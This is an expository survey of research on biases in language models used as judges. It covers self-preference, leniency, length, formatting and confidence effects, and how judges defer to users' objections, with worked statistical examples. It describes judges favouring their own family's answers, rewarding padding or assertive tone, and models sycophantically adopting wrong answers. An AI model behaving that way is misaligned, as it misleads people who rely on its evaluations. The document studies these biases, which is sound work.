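The judges preferred another model's wrong answer to a right one about a third of the time. Self-preference in the strict sense cannot be the cause. Possible causes include uncertainty about the right answer, attraction to surface features such as length or a confident tone, and leniency. This explanation is an inference from the results, not a conclusion that Roytburg and colleagues draw.

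An equal bonus for both answers cancels in a pairwise comparison, so leniency could contribute only by making a judge overlook faults. Roytburg and colleagues favour uncertainty as the explanation. They found that a judge's votes were about as uncertain on its own wrong answers as on other models' wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.85 across the experiments. But a judge that considers both answers good enough would also split its votes, so this result doesn't distinguish uncertainty from leniency.

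Pointwise grading with the same replacement would distinguish them better. The judge would accept or reject each right answer, each of its own wrong answers, and each matched wrong answer from another model. These three invented judges show why all three groups of answers are needed.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Own wrong answers accepted | Other models' wrong answers accepted | d′ on other models' wrong answers | c on other models' wrong answers |
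|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 60% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| E | 90% | 60% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| F | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |

Testing the judges only on their own wrong answers would give the same false-accept rate for all three. Judge D favours its own answers and is moderately lenient towards other models' answers. Judge E shows no self-preference but is much more lenient than Judge D towards other models' answers. Judge F cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so its false-accept rate does not indicate leniency. The right answers should also come from other models, or self-preference could distort d′ and c.

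The prompt should not say who wrote the answer. In a second experiment, Chae, Kim and colleagues described the same selections as either the judge's own or another language model's. Calling them the judge's own raised scores by 0.43 points on average, whether or not it was true. The answer also should not appear in the judge's side of a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that judges can grade work more leniently when it is placed in their own earlier turn, whatever the prompt says about authorship.

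## Panels in which every judge scores every model

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average score of 8.5 and another model's answers 7.5. The judge may favour itself, its own answers may be better, or it may be generous to both models. One judge's scores aren't enough to tell which. A crossed panel, in which several judges score the same answers by several models, provides more evidence. Leniency raises a judge's scores for every model, while self-preference raises them further for its own answers or those of its family (related models from the same developer).

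### Two judges and two models

Let model 1 and model 2 each grade both models' answers.

| | Answers by model 1 | Answers by model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Judge 2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Judge 1 is more lenient than judge 2 by 1.0 on average. It also scores model 1's answers 1.0 higher than model 2's, while judge 2 scores both models the same, so the judge-by-writer interaction is (8.5 − 7.5) − (7.0 − 7.0) = 1.0. Neither a judge's general leniency nor a model's general quality can produce this interaction.

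The interaction equals the sum of the two judges' bonuses for their own answers, but the four scores don't determine how much of that sum comes from each judge. Each row below reproduces the scores exactly.

| Who favours itself | Judge 1's bonus | Judge 2's bonus | Model 1's real lead in quality | Judge 1's extra leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only judge 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only judge 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
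| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Even the leniency of 1.0 is therefore right only if both judges favour themselves equally.

A judge with no model in the contest can help decide between the two rows. If it gives both models 6.5, the first row fits, and if it gives them 7.0 and 6.0, the second does, provided that it has no favourite. Answers by an outside model also help, because they show how far the judges differ when neither has a stake. *CompanionBench* (2026) applies this method by measuring how much higher a judge scores its own developer's systems than the other judges do, then subtracting the same difference for systems unrelated to any judge. By this measure, GPT-5.1 favoured OpenAI's systems even when its own answers were excluded. With three or more models that all grade one another, the scores can also identify which judges show favouritism. *M-GATE* (2026) compared each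 of three judges with the mean of the other two and found the effect mainly in Google's judge.

Ground truth serves the same purpose as an outside judge and also establishes the correct absolute level of the scores. If experts give both models 7.5, judge 1 scores model 2 accurately and overrates only itself, and judge 2 is too strict by 0.5.

*DistressBench* (2026) shows how general leniency can look like favouritism. Three judges scored 25 models' replies to simulated people in distress, on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the most lenient judge, by 0.075 relative to the panel, and a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.2, ranked first. But after the researchers adjusted for each judge's leniency and each model's average quality, Maverick's scores for its own family were 0.009 lower than expected. Removing Maverick from the panel lowered Muse Spark's score by 0.069, slightly less than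 the 0.076 drop for models unrelated to any judge.

### Regression on a human reference

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, built human ratings into the comparison. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers on six criteria, such as completeness and correctness. Three trained people also rated every answer, and their mean serves as the reference score S. The regression is

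score = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ·own + λ·family + η + error.

- α is a baseline that all judges share.
- δⱼ is a fixed shift for judge j.
- βⱼ is how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones.
- γⱼ is the judge's bonus for its own answers ("own" is 1 for those and 0 otherwise).
- λ is the bonus for other models in the judge's family, with a separate value for each family.
- η is a shift for each criterion, since some are easier to satisfy.

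Leniency depends on both δⱼ and βⱼ. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge with α + δⱼ = 0.5 and βⱼ = 0.5 gives 1.0 to an answer people rate 1.0, but 0.7 to one they rate 0.4. This judge is lenient only towards weak answers, so its average score on a set of good ones would not reveal the leniency.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings predicted. Two older Claude models gave their own answers almost no bonus, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about that size.

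Noise in the human ratings could produce a bonus of this size. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because nearly every answer scored well. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, averaged only 0.28 out of 1, and by the standard formula the mean of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.54. If a judge's own answers were really 0.04 better than the others', about half of that difference would be attributed to quality in the regression, and the other half, about 0.02, would appear as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results with unrelated models' ratings as the reference, so noise is a less likely explanation, but still a possible one.

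### Rasch models of severity

A linear regression treats every step on the scale as equal, although a judge that already gives nines has little room for a bonus. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from research on human examiners, avoids this by modelling the odds of each score against the one below it. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it to ratings of news summaries:

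log odds = θ − ρ − δ − τ.

θ is the quality of the summary and ρ is the severity of the judge, so a lenient judge has a low ρ. δ is now the difficulty of the criterion, and is higher where good scores are harder to earn. The threshold τ is the difficulty of moving from a given score to the next. Lowering ρ by 0.69 doubles the odds of the higher score in each pair of adjacent scores.

An own-family term turns this into a test of favouritism:

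log odds = θ − ρ − δ − τ + φ·F,

where F is 1 if the judge and the writer belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, and φ is that judge's bonus. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted a term of the same form to hate-speech ratings, with the group that a comment targeted in place of the writer's family. Of 126 combinations of judge and group, 82 differed significantly from zero, so judges can have quite specific biases on top of their general severity.

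Using log odds instead of percentage points can change which judge looks biased. A judge that accepts 90% of other models' answers and 95% of its own has a gap of 5 points, and one that accepts 50% and 68% has a gap of 18 points. In log odds, both gaps are about 0.75.

### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* applied a crossed design to four families of open-weight models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own text, because the answers from its family came from a different model. Each comparison split one point between two answers, so general leniency again cancels out.

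The researchers kept the writer fixed and compared judges, down a column of the table of results. The more obvious statistic compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, along a row, but it correlated at 0.95 with the families' general strength, because strong families win more often whoever judges them. In the table below, support is the share of points that a family's answers won. The row comparison for Llama and Gemma is derived from the published support figures.

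| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Row comparison | Column comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

By rows, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi perfectly fair. By columns, their lifts are identical.

The other three judges aren't neutral, however, so the problem with the two-by-two table returns in a milder form. When the Gemma judge favours Gemma over Llama, Llama gets less support from the other judges, which makes its lift look larger. If each judge gives its own family a bonus taken evenly from the other three, the published lifts imply bonuses of about 6.9 points for Gemma, 6.0 each for Qwen and Yi, and 1.3 for Llama, whose true bonus could easily be zero.

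Familiar text may explain much of the family preference. The judge assigned a token (a word or part of one) in a relative's answer about twice the probability of one in an unrelated model's answer. Controlling for this predictability cut the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the preference, because some shared trait could make text both easier to predict and more appealing. A proper test would vary predictability while holding quality fixed. Differences in quality are a less promising explanation, because adding human verdicts on 248 pairs barely changed the coefficient. However, the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled.

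Self-preference doesn't appear in every crossed panel. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models described products, papers and films, then each chose between the models' descriptions and human-written ones. The models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted from how often each writer's text was chosen and how often each chooser picked model-written text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design had a 97% chance of detecting a self-preference effect of 5 points, so a large effect is unlikely for these models on this task.

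Żatuchin also calculated how to make such a panel more sensitive. With five models, raising the number of trials per combination from 200 to 3,000 improves the chance of detecting a 5-point bonus from 66% to 85%. Eight models with 200 trials per combination do just as well, with far fewer trials in total. Treating every trial as independent would have made the 1.9 points look highly significant, because it ignores the variation between combinations of models, which more trials can't remove.

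### Twelve judges scoring the same essays

When judges score human-written answers, they cannot favor their own, but they can still differ in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data, then had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below (Claude Sonnet 4.6), but all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56. Adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation, so a judge chosen by correlation alone may still be lenient or severe.

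Severity also changed from one version of a model to the next.

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts are larger than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter, which is hard to reconcile with a steady drift towards approval. But the versions differ in many ways, possibly including the software that serves them, so the shifts can't be attributed to any one part of training.

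One severity figure per judge may be too simple, because severity may vary with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human marks include some that the humans marked too low. Sunkavalli checked for this in the English essays by grouping them by one human's marks and measuring severity against another's. The pattern held in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

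The audit also measured halo, the tendency of a general impression to influence scores on separate criteria. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same traits of the same essays as the two human raters, no model showed more halo than the more affected human. The planned comparison had suggested more halo in the models than in trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for each group. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the models' halo. Five favourable scores given in one reply are therefore weaker evidence of quality than five given separately.

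### Leniency that the whole panel shares

Adding 1 to every essay's quality (θ) and every judge's severity (ρ) leaves the Rasch formula unchanged, so better essays with stricter judges would produce the same scores as worse essays with more lenient judges. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* describes the usual choice, which is to set the judges' average severity to zero. Each judge's severity is then relative to the panel, and leniency that all the judges share counts as essay quality.

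The panel's average was a misleading baseline for the English essays. Nova 2 Lite scored about 8% of the scale above it, which made it look like the most lenient judge, but it was 12% too strict compared with the human raters. All 11 judges were too strict on every set. Sachdeva and Boudol also found that all nine of their models labelled comments hateful more readily than the median human did. Comparing judges only with each other also hides tastes they share. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Without the human choices, the results would have suggested that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions. If assistant training makes every judge on a panel more lenient, comparing the judges with each other won't reveal that either.

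A modest number of labelled answers can set the zero point for judges' severity. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate each judge's average shift and subtracted it from the scores on other essays. With a pass mark of 600, the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share that it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. The adjustment corrected Nova Lite's severity, but its scores still didn't reliably separate essays that deserved to pass from those that didn't.

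## Longer and more confident answers: bias or better quality

The judges on a panel may all give higher scores for features such as length, a long list of references or a confident tone. This can look like leniency because it raises the scores of some wrong answers. It can also be justified, because longer and more confident answers are sometimes better.

### The most citations and the highest score

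In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to answer questions about European financial regulation for which two EU regulators had published official answers. Three judges from different companies (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) read the official answer and scored each reply from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, staying on topic and citation quality. The researchers compared SFT, DPO and two DPO variants (Dr. DPO and GRPO) on 100 unseen questions.

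They also computed citation F1, which needs no judge. A program extracts the legal provisions that a reply cites and compares them with those in the official answer. F1 combines precision (the share of the reply's citations that match) with recall (the share of the official citations that the reply includes).

| Training | Judges' score | Words per answer | Citations per answer | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
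| None | 1.959 | – | – | 0.245 |
| SFT | 2.281 | 300 | 5.11 | 0.181 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 237 | 1.59 | 0.229 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 223 | 1.93 | 0.223 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 200 | 1.79 | 0.229 |

The SFT model had the highest score and the lowest F1. Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that the judges took a dense list of citations as a sign of a well-grounded answer, and they attribute the SFT model's advantage almost entirely to citation quality. But in their detailed scores, citation quality accounts for about a third of the SFT model's gain over the untrained model. The SFT model gained 0.53 points for staying on topic, 0.42 for citation quality, 0.31 for completeness and 0.02 for accuracy.

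The judges were not lenient about the citations either. The SFT model averaged 2.17 for citation quality, and the grading instructions define a 2 as mostly generic citations or several incorrect ones. The judges may have ranked the models wrongly, but they did not rate poor citations as good.

The SFT model may also have learned these particular judges' preferences, because the same three judges had selected its training examples. Those examples included only questions where all three preferred the same answer and at least one preferred it by 1.5 points or more. The training changed the model that wrote the answers, not the judges, so the study cannot test inherited leniency.

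### What citation F1 can establish

If a reply cites n provisions, the official answer cites g, and m of them match, then

F1 = 2m / (n + g).

Suppose the official answer cites two provisions. A reply that cites one of them and nothing else scores 0.67, while a reply that cites both plus three others scores 0.57. The three extra citations lower the score even if they are relevant law that the regulator did not mention.

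If official answers cite two provisions on average, the formula implies roughly 0.64 matches per answer for SFT and 0.41 for DPO. These figures are approximate because the formula is applied to averages. The SFT model would have more matches than the DPO model unless official answers cited about a dozen provisions each. It may have found more of the right provisions while also adding more unmatched ones, about 4.5 per answer compared with 1.2 for DPO.

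The low F1 shows that the SFT model's citations matched the official ones less well overall, which is a serious fault if a compliance officer has to check every reference. Rakhmasari and colleagues say most of the unmatched citations are fabricated, but the F1 score doesn't establish that. Someone would have to check whether each provision exists and supports the claim.

F1 also doesn't measure whether the conclusion is right. One question asked whether a particular article on customer authentication applies to invoice payments covered by a credit line. The official answer is yes. The GRPO model gave that answer in 24 words and cited only the article named in the question. The SFT model wrote 415 words with seven citations, misstated the rule and tentatively reached the right conclusion. The judges preferred the SFT model's citations. The short answer is clearly better here, but a model can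 get a nonzero F1 just by repeating the citation in the question. No human rated the 100 test answers, so their overall quality is unknown.

### When confidence is evidence

Confident answers can be more accurate. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each both in full and without the name or detail that identified its subject. Two people checked the answers against a key and recorded whether each one contained a hedge, such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. The missing details do not explain the gap, because the published rates imply that on the complete questions alone, about 64% of hedged answers and 35% of unhedged ones were wrong.

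A judge that knew nothing about the subject would therefore do better than chance by accepting every unhedged answer and rejecting every hedged one. It would accept 88.9% of the right answers and 75.3% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −0.95. This judge is following a weak but real clue, and it accepts so many wrong answers because the models seldom hedge. Its error rates alone would make it look very lenient.

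Numerical confidence can also be informative even when it is far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of 100 mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it resolved 10.3%. But when a conjecture it resolved was compared with one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Confidence was less informative in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where six models guessed which text a teenager had written. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong.

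Whether longer answers are better depends on the task. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated answers of known relative quality, and the longer answer was better in 99.3% of pairs. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found the opposite in mathematical reasoning. On one set of problems, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. Harder problems probably produce both longer responses and more errors, so the extra length may not be what causes the errors.

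### What a length adjustment assumes

An early remedy was length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The adjustment fits a logistic regression,

log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term,

then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

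Suppose a model's answers match the baseline's length in half of the pairs, where it wins 50%, and are longer in the other half, where it wins 70%. Its raw win rate is 60%, and its length-adjusted win rate is about 50%. The adjusted figure is fairer if the extra text is padding that the judge favors, but if the extra text covers a requirement that the baseline missed, the adjustment has removed credit for real quality. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, so no regression on them can distinguish the two. The adjustment assumes that the advantage associated with length is bias and that an answer could be shortened without losing anything of value.

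Several findings make this assumption doubtful. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of training with grading rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that required something to be present. Answers that met those criteria tended to be longer, so we would expect even a perfect judge to favor longer answers. The completeness score in *FinRegQA-EU* is also a criterion that requires something to be present.

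No single correction for length can suit every dataset. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' descriptions of answers with the preferred answers in 17 datasets. The preferred answer tended to be the wordier one in Nectar but the less wordy one in PPE Best-of-K.

Changing an answer's length helps isolate length bias only if the content stays the same. *JudgmentBench* generated new versions of its answers with the lengths reversed and had the same people judge them. It acknowledges that this could not isolate length bias, because rewriting an answer to a word count may also change its quality.

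### Adding words without information

A padding test avoids this problem by lengthening an answer without adding facts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call a tie. Another set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the table, a preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

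| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs. The two tests have to be interpreted together, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score on the second. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 seem to have recognised useful content without favouring padding, although −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs.

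The judges' preference for markdown is harder to defend as a judgment of readability. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

These five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and padding matters less for some stronger models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the effect of a fixed padding text was 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Some reward models now err toward concise answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the right solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise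 and 56.2% when it was verbose.

Judges can still prefer more detailed answers after the effect of length is removed. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o was 59.0 percentage points more accurate when the answer that people preferred was also the more informative one. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the gap was still 44.6 points. In one example, a judge preferred an answer that named a specific park, although the same model, when asked directly, correctly answered that the image didn't show the name. This looks like leniency towards a visible error, but the judge may have been applying the criteria it was given, since typical judging prompts ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy.

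### Rewriting an answer to sound more confident

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how length and assertiveness affect judges by rewriting pairs of answers that people had already compared. For the assertiveness test, a model made the worse answer sound more certain and the better one less certain, and was told to change as little else as possible. For the length test, it made the worse answer longer and the better one shorter. A stronger model then removed pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

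| Judge | Flipped by length | Flipped by assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B (trained as a judge) | 51.2% | 68.4% |
| Auto-J 13B (trained as a judge) | 73.8% | 45.5% |

Assertiveness had less effect than length on most of these judges, and the two small models trained for judging did badly on both. But the percentages overstate the effect because they count only flips from right to wrong. Over all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 percentage points of accuracy over 4,504 verdicts. Many of its flips could be due to chance. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a difference too large to be due to chance.

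Hedging, unlike padding, changes what an answer claims, so a good judge should not always ignore it. The Brier score, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses to grade stated confidence, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A right answer scores 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 60%. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. A judge that follows this rule rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. If confident wording makes a judge accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, the judge is responding to the tone.

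### Surface features that judges agree on

Using several judges offers little protection against bias if they all favor the same features. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the writing of 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. The ranking correlation overstates the judges' agreement, because averaging over 100 tasks removes most of the disagreement and the models ranged from very weak to strong.

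One task was to write an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China. Gemini gave one pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. Both praised its formatting and professional tone, and neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the judges had to write down facts about the subject before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. Claude could produce the relevant facts but hadn't used them the first time, so its first score is weak evidence of leniency.

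This extra step reduced agreement between the judges by 21% on one model's answers and 34% on another's. Song and colleagues infer that the original agreement rested largely on surface features. Another possible reason for the drop is that each judge also wrote its own grading criteria in the new procedure. In a further test, giving the judges the same five headings for their criteria raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.54 for one model's answers and from 0.25 to 0.70 for the other's. The study has no human scores, so it cannot show which set of verdicts was more accurate.

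*JudgeProfile* gives more direct evidence of what judges agree on. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute, such as detail or clarity. They agreed much less on the attributes that matter most for leniency, with 66.0% agreement on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Unanimity among judges, which *FinRegQA-EU* required for its training examples, may therefore reflect an answer's visible qualities more than its correctness.

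### Testing within right and within wrong answers

Most of these experiments ask the judge to compare two answers, so general leniency cancels out. To separate leniency from a preference for longer answers, the judge has to accept or reject single answers, with right and wrong ones analysed separately. Each question needs a right and a wrong answer, each in a short and a padded version. People should check that the padded versions keep the original facts. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), graduate students did this by comparing 250 padded answers with the originals.

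In this invented example, a checkpoint accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, whether the answers are short or long. Three different kinds of further training turn it into judges G, H and J.

| Judge | Right, short | Right, padded | Wrong, short | Wrong, padded | d′, short / padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| G | 80% | 97% | 10% | 39% | 2.1 / 2.2 |
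| H | 92% | 92% | 25% | 25% | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| J | 80% | 80% | 10% | 39% | 2.1 / 1.1 |

All three judges now accept about 25% of the wrong answers overall, but only H has become more lenient in general. G now favors longer answers, so it accepts more padded ones, right or wrong. J has become worse at finding errors in long text. Its criterion c on padded answers also falls, from +0.22 to −0.28, so a lower c is not enough to identify leniency without the change in d′.

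The same comparison works for confidence, with a hedged and an unhedged version of every answer. General leniency would make a judge accept more wrong answers in all four combinations of length and confidence, while d′ stayed about the same. An increase only among the long or confident answers would suggest a bias toward those features instead. A judge with both problems would accept more wrong answers in every combination, with the largest increase among the long, confident ones.

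## The same disagreement in a chat and in a grading task

A judge may react to what someone says about an answer as well as to the answer itself, and chat assistants often back down when a user objects. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models back down as readily when they grade. They gave each model the same two conflicting arguments twice, once with one as the model's earlier answer and the other as a user's objection, and once with both as responses to compare.

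Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, which covered common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, the researchers collected about 330 to 590 questions that another model had answered differently. The model's own answer was right on about half of these, and the other model's answer was right on the rest.

In the chat, the model answered first, and then the user sent the rival's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In the grading task, one prompt contained the question and both responses, and the model decided which was correct. On average, models adopted a wrong rival answer 45% of the time in the chat and 31% in the grading task. They adopted a right one 66% of the time in the chat and 56% in the grading task.

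The table applies the earlier formulas to the published rates for five of the models, counting a switch to the rival answer as a "yes" response. A lower c therefore means a stronger tendency to switch.

| Model | Adopts wrong rival, chat / grading | Adopts right rival, chat / grading | d′, chat / grading | c, chat / grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% / 13.4% | 49.0% / 39.7% | 0.70 / 0.85 | +0.37 / +0.68 |
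| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% / 22.3% | 45.6% / 41.1% | 0.49 / 0.54 | +0.35 / +0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% / 25.7% | 80.6% / 55.6% | 0.87 / 0.79 | −0.43 / +0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% / 43.4% | 91.6% / 69.7% | 0.53 / 0.68 | −1.12 / −0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% / 35.7% | 46.6% / 54.5% | 0.53 / 0.48 | +0.35 / +0.13 |

Most models switched answers more often in the chat than when grading, but they told right rival answers from wrong ones about equally well in both. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which switched more often when grading.

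### What the contrast isolates

The arguments were the same in both settings, so their quality cannot explain the difference, and the way the disagreement was presented to the model must matter. This is evidence against sycophancy carrying over unchanged from chat to grading. A chat sycophancy score would predict GPT-4o mini's behaviour as a judge particularly badly. Overall switching rates in the two settings correlate at 0.83 across the eight models, but this need not reflect a shared trait. Weaker models more often faced a stronger model's argument, so they had good reason to switch in both settings.

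The two prompts differed in more than the user's role. The grading prompt asked the model to analyse both responses before choosing, while the chat message asked only for a letter. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy in final decisions, although it sometimes masks sycophancy with one-sided arguments or calculation errors. The lack of analysis in the chat could therefore explain part of the gap. The grading prompt also labelled the responses as first and second, which could have introduced position bias.

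The chat message asked the model to "assess the following reasoning" and didn't say that the user agreed with the rival argument. The comparison therefore tests how the model responds to an argument in a user's turn, not to a belief the user professes. A tighter version would use the same instructions and allow the same analysis in both settings, changing only who presents the argument.

### Wrong reasoning and casual wording

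Kim and Khashabi also varied the user's message. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| What the user sent | Adopts wrong rival | Adopts right rival |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request, rival answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Formal request, about half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal request, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| A short remark on where the arguments diverge | 38.1% | 58.8% |
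| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Detailed reasoning made a wrong answer almost three times as persuasive as giving only its letter, and a right answer twice as persuasive. Switching was also related to the quality of the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the arguments in 319 of the full-reasoning cases on a 25-point scale. When a model switched answers, the rival's argument scored 0.89 points higher than its own on average, and when it didn't switch, its own scored 2.58 points higher.

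Models adopted the wrong answer more than four times as often after the flat assertion in the last row as after the formal request in the first, though the assertion contains no more evidence. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to its casual, assertive style. Style may not be the whole explanation, because the formal request, unlike the casual messages, also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account and to reply in a fixed format.

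### Deference and leniency

In all these tests, a model chooses between two answers, so the tests cannot measure leniency. Two invented judges that accept or reject one answer at a time show how leniency differs from deference.

| Judge | Answer | No view stated | User says it is right | User says it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, deferential | Right | 80% accepted | 95% | 45% |
| K, deferential | Wrong | 10% accepted | 40% | 2% |
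| L, lenient | Right | 95% accepted | 95% | 95% |
| L, lenient | Wrong | 40% accepted | 40% | 40% |

Deference can therefore lower a grade, while leniency raises grades even when nobody has stated a view. If users always vouch for their own work, K and L give identical results, so a test has to include users who criticize their work and users who give no opinion.

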